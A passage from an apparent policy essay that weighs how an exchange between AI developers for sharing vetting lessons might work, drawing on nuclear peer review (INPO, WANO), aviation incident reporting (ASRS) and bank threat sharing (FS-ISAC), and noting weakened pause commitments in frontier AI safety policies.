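Companies with similar safety policies may also have copied from the same outsider. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and now offers developers example drafts. Google DeepMind and Magic both based their security measures on work by RAND, an American research organisation. Good practice did spread in these cases, but not because of an exchange between companies.

*Peer Group Governance* (2026) argues that large US corporations pick up governance policies directly from companies they have named as peers, often when setting executive pay. It presents this as one of several channels, so a resemblance between two policies can't show which channel produced it. Microsoft promises in its policy to share and use best practice through bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and Google DeepMind says in its own that it considers information from industry forums when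 updating its framework. These are statements of intent, and better evidence that a practice had spread would be an entry in a policy's change log naming the shared record behind the change.

A practice can also spread without being good. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. This may be the clearest convergence in the index, and its reviewers thought it had undermined safety policies across the industry. (A company could reply that pausing alone would only hand the lead to someone less careful.)

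Companies don't always do what their documents promise. The reviewers found that Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but that the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

Other industries have for decades checked whether safety practice spreads. After the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial US reactor has belonged to it. Its inspectors visit each site about every two years, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

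INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how INPO checks nuclear plants. Teams that include staff from other companies compare each plant with standards that are often stricter than the legal ones. The plant gets a confidential written report and numerical rating, and INPO follows up to verify the corrections. If a company doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company, though it had never needed to by 2007. Suspension would have made insurance harder to get, and the industry's collective insurer already read the inspection reports.

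Companies also took part because the public would blame all of them for one company's accident. The title of Rees's book on the industry's self-regulation, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this shared risk. An executive quoted by Claims Journal (2010) described the effect of this pressure: "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately."

INPO has evidence that US nuclear plants improved. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, most plants had no such shutdowns, and radiation doses and staff accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level. Few safety exchanges have evidence this good, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement INPO caused. The figures come from INPO itself, the government regulator was also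 demanding changes after Three Mile Island, and every US operator belonged to INPO, so there was no comparison group.

Peer inspections also missed problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor. INPO sent every US plant an account of what had gone wrong, with recommendations. By 2007, every plant had carried out the recommendations, and INPO's teams had reviewed what each had done. An AI exchange could copy this kind of review to check that recipients have changed their practice.

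The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) took peer review worldwide. Operators founded it in Moscow in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It brought Soviet and Western plants into one system during the Cold War, which is an encouraging precedent for including Chinese AI developers. But WANO can't rely on one national regulator or insurer to back up its advice, and it keeps its reviews confidential, so outsiders have little evidence of their effect. Peer reviewers can also find only the problems they are asked to look for, and WANO extended its reviews to cover preparation for severe accidents only after the Fukushima accident in 2011.

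### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction and descended too early, but avoided a crash. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew that hadn't heard the warning made the same mistake and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA took over the reports and created the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Its analysts remove identifying details, warn those who can fix urgent problems, and publish the reports in a database.

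Pilots have a personal reason to use the reporting system. If they report an accidental violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports, which shows that people trust it enough to use it. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how often mistakes happen or whether the system has made flying safer.

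The protection applies to the person who reports, and employees of AI companies lack this protection. A company could promise not to discipline staff who promptly report an honest vetting mistake to the exchange through an approved channel, but it couldn't promise them immunity from regulators or lawsuits.

### Banks that share warnings

US financial firms founded the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) in 1999, after a presidential directive encouraged industries to share threat information. Members send each other warnings about attacks, anonymously if they prefer, with labels that limit who may see them. They take part mainly because criminals who attack one bank may later attack another. In 2014, US banking regulators recommended that banks of every size join.

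FS-ISAC, through which banks share warnings about cyberattacks, is the closest of the older systems to an exchange between AI companies, because banks compete for customers and face attackers who adapt. It is also the hardest to judge from outside. Its membership and the number of warnings show how active it is, but a small bank can read every warning and send none. A fall in fraud could come from the banks' own spending on security. FS-ISAC's practice exercises, in which members respond to a simulated attack, come closer to testing whether firms can act on the warnings they receive.

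| System | Why firms or people take part | Why they act on what they learn | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | One accident would hurt every company | Ratings, pressure from other chief executives, insurance | Verified fixes; better results over 25 years |
| WANO | The same, worldwide | Mostly pressure from peers | Near-universal membership |
| ASRS | Protection from penalties | Warnings to those who can fix the problem | More than two million reports |
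| FS-ISAC | Early warning of shared attackers | Self-protection | Wide membership; practice exercises |

### Where the comparison fails

INPO had an easier task than an AI exchange would. For most of its early history, US power companies had regional monopolies and didn't compete for customers, so they had little to lose by helping another plant. But Larch's developer could lose customers by helping a competitor to vet faster. Competition doesn't have to end sharing. By 2007 some US utilities did compete, and INPO reported that they had reaffirmed their commitment to sharing, though by then they had built up almost three decades of trust.

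The US oil industry offers a test in more competitive conditions. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, a federal commission suggested, under the chapter heading *Safety is not proprietary*, that oil companies create a similar institute. The commission wanted a separate body, but the companies placed their new safety centre inside the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power because this would damage its credibility. An AI exchange should not lobby for the same reason.

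AI companies also lack INPO's means of putting pressure on members. No collective insurer reads their vetting records, and a scandal at one company may send its customers to another. METR has tried out risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These resemble outside inspections, but METR has no power comparable to INPO's power to suspend a member. Large customers or insurers could apply some pressure by asking whether a developer had fixed the problems its peers found.

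The biggest difference from nuclear power may be how quickly AI access changes. A reactor runs for decades, so a lesson about a valve stays useful for years. The access Daybreak Blue provided changed within four months, and at that rate a programme could change six times between two INPO-style inspections. An AI exchange would therefore need smaller, more frequent checks. It could send every member five test applications a month and, 30 days after each warning, test whether the same trick still works.
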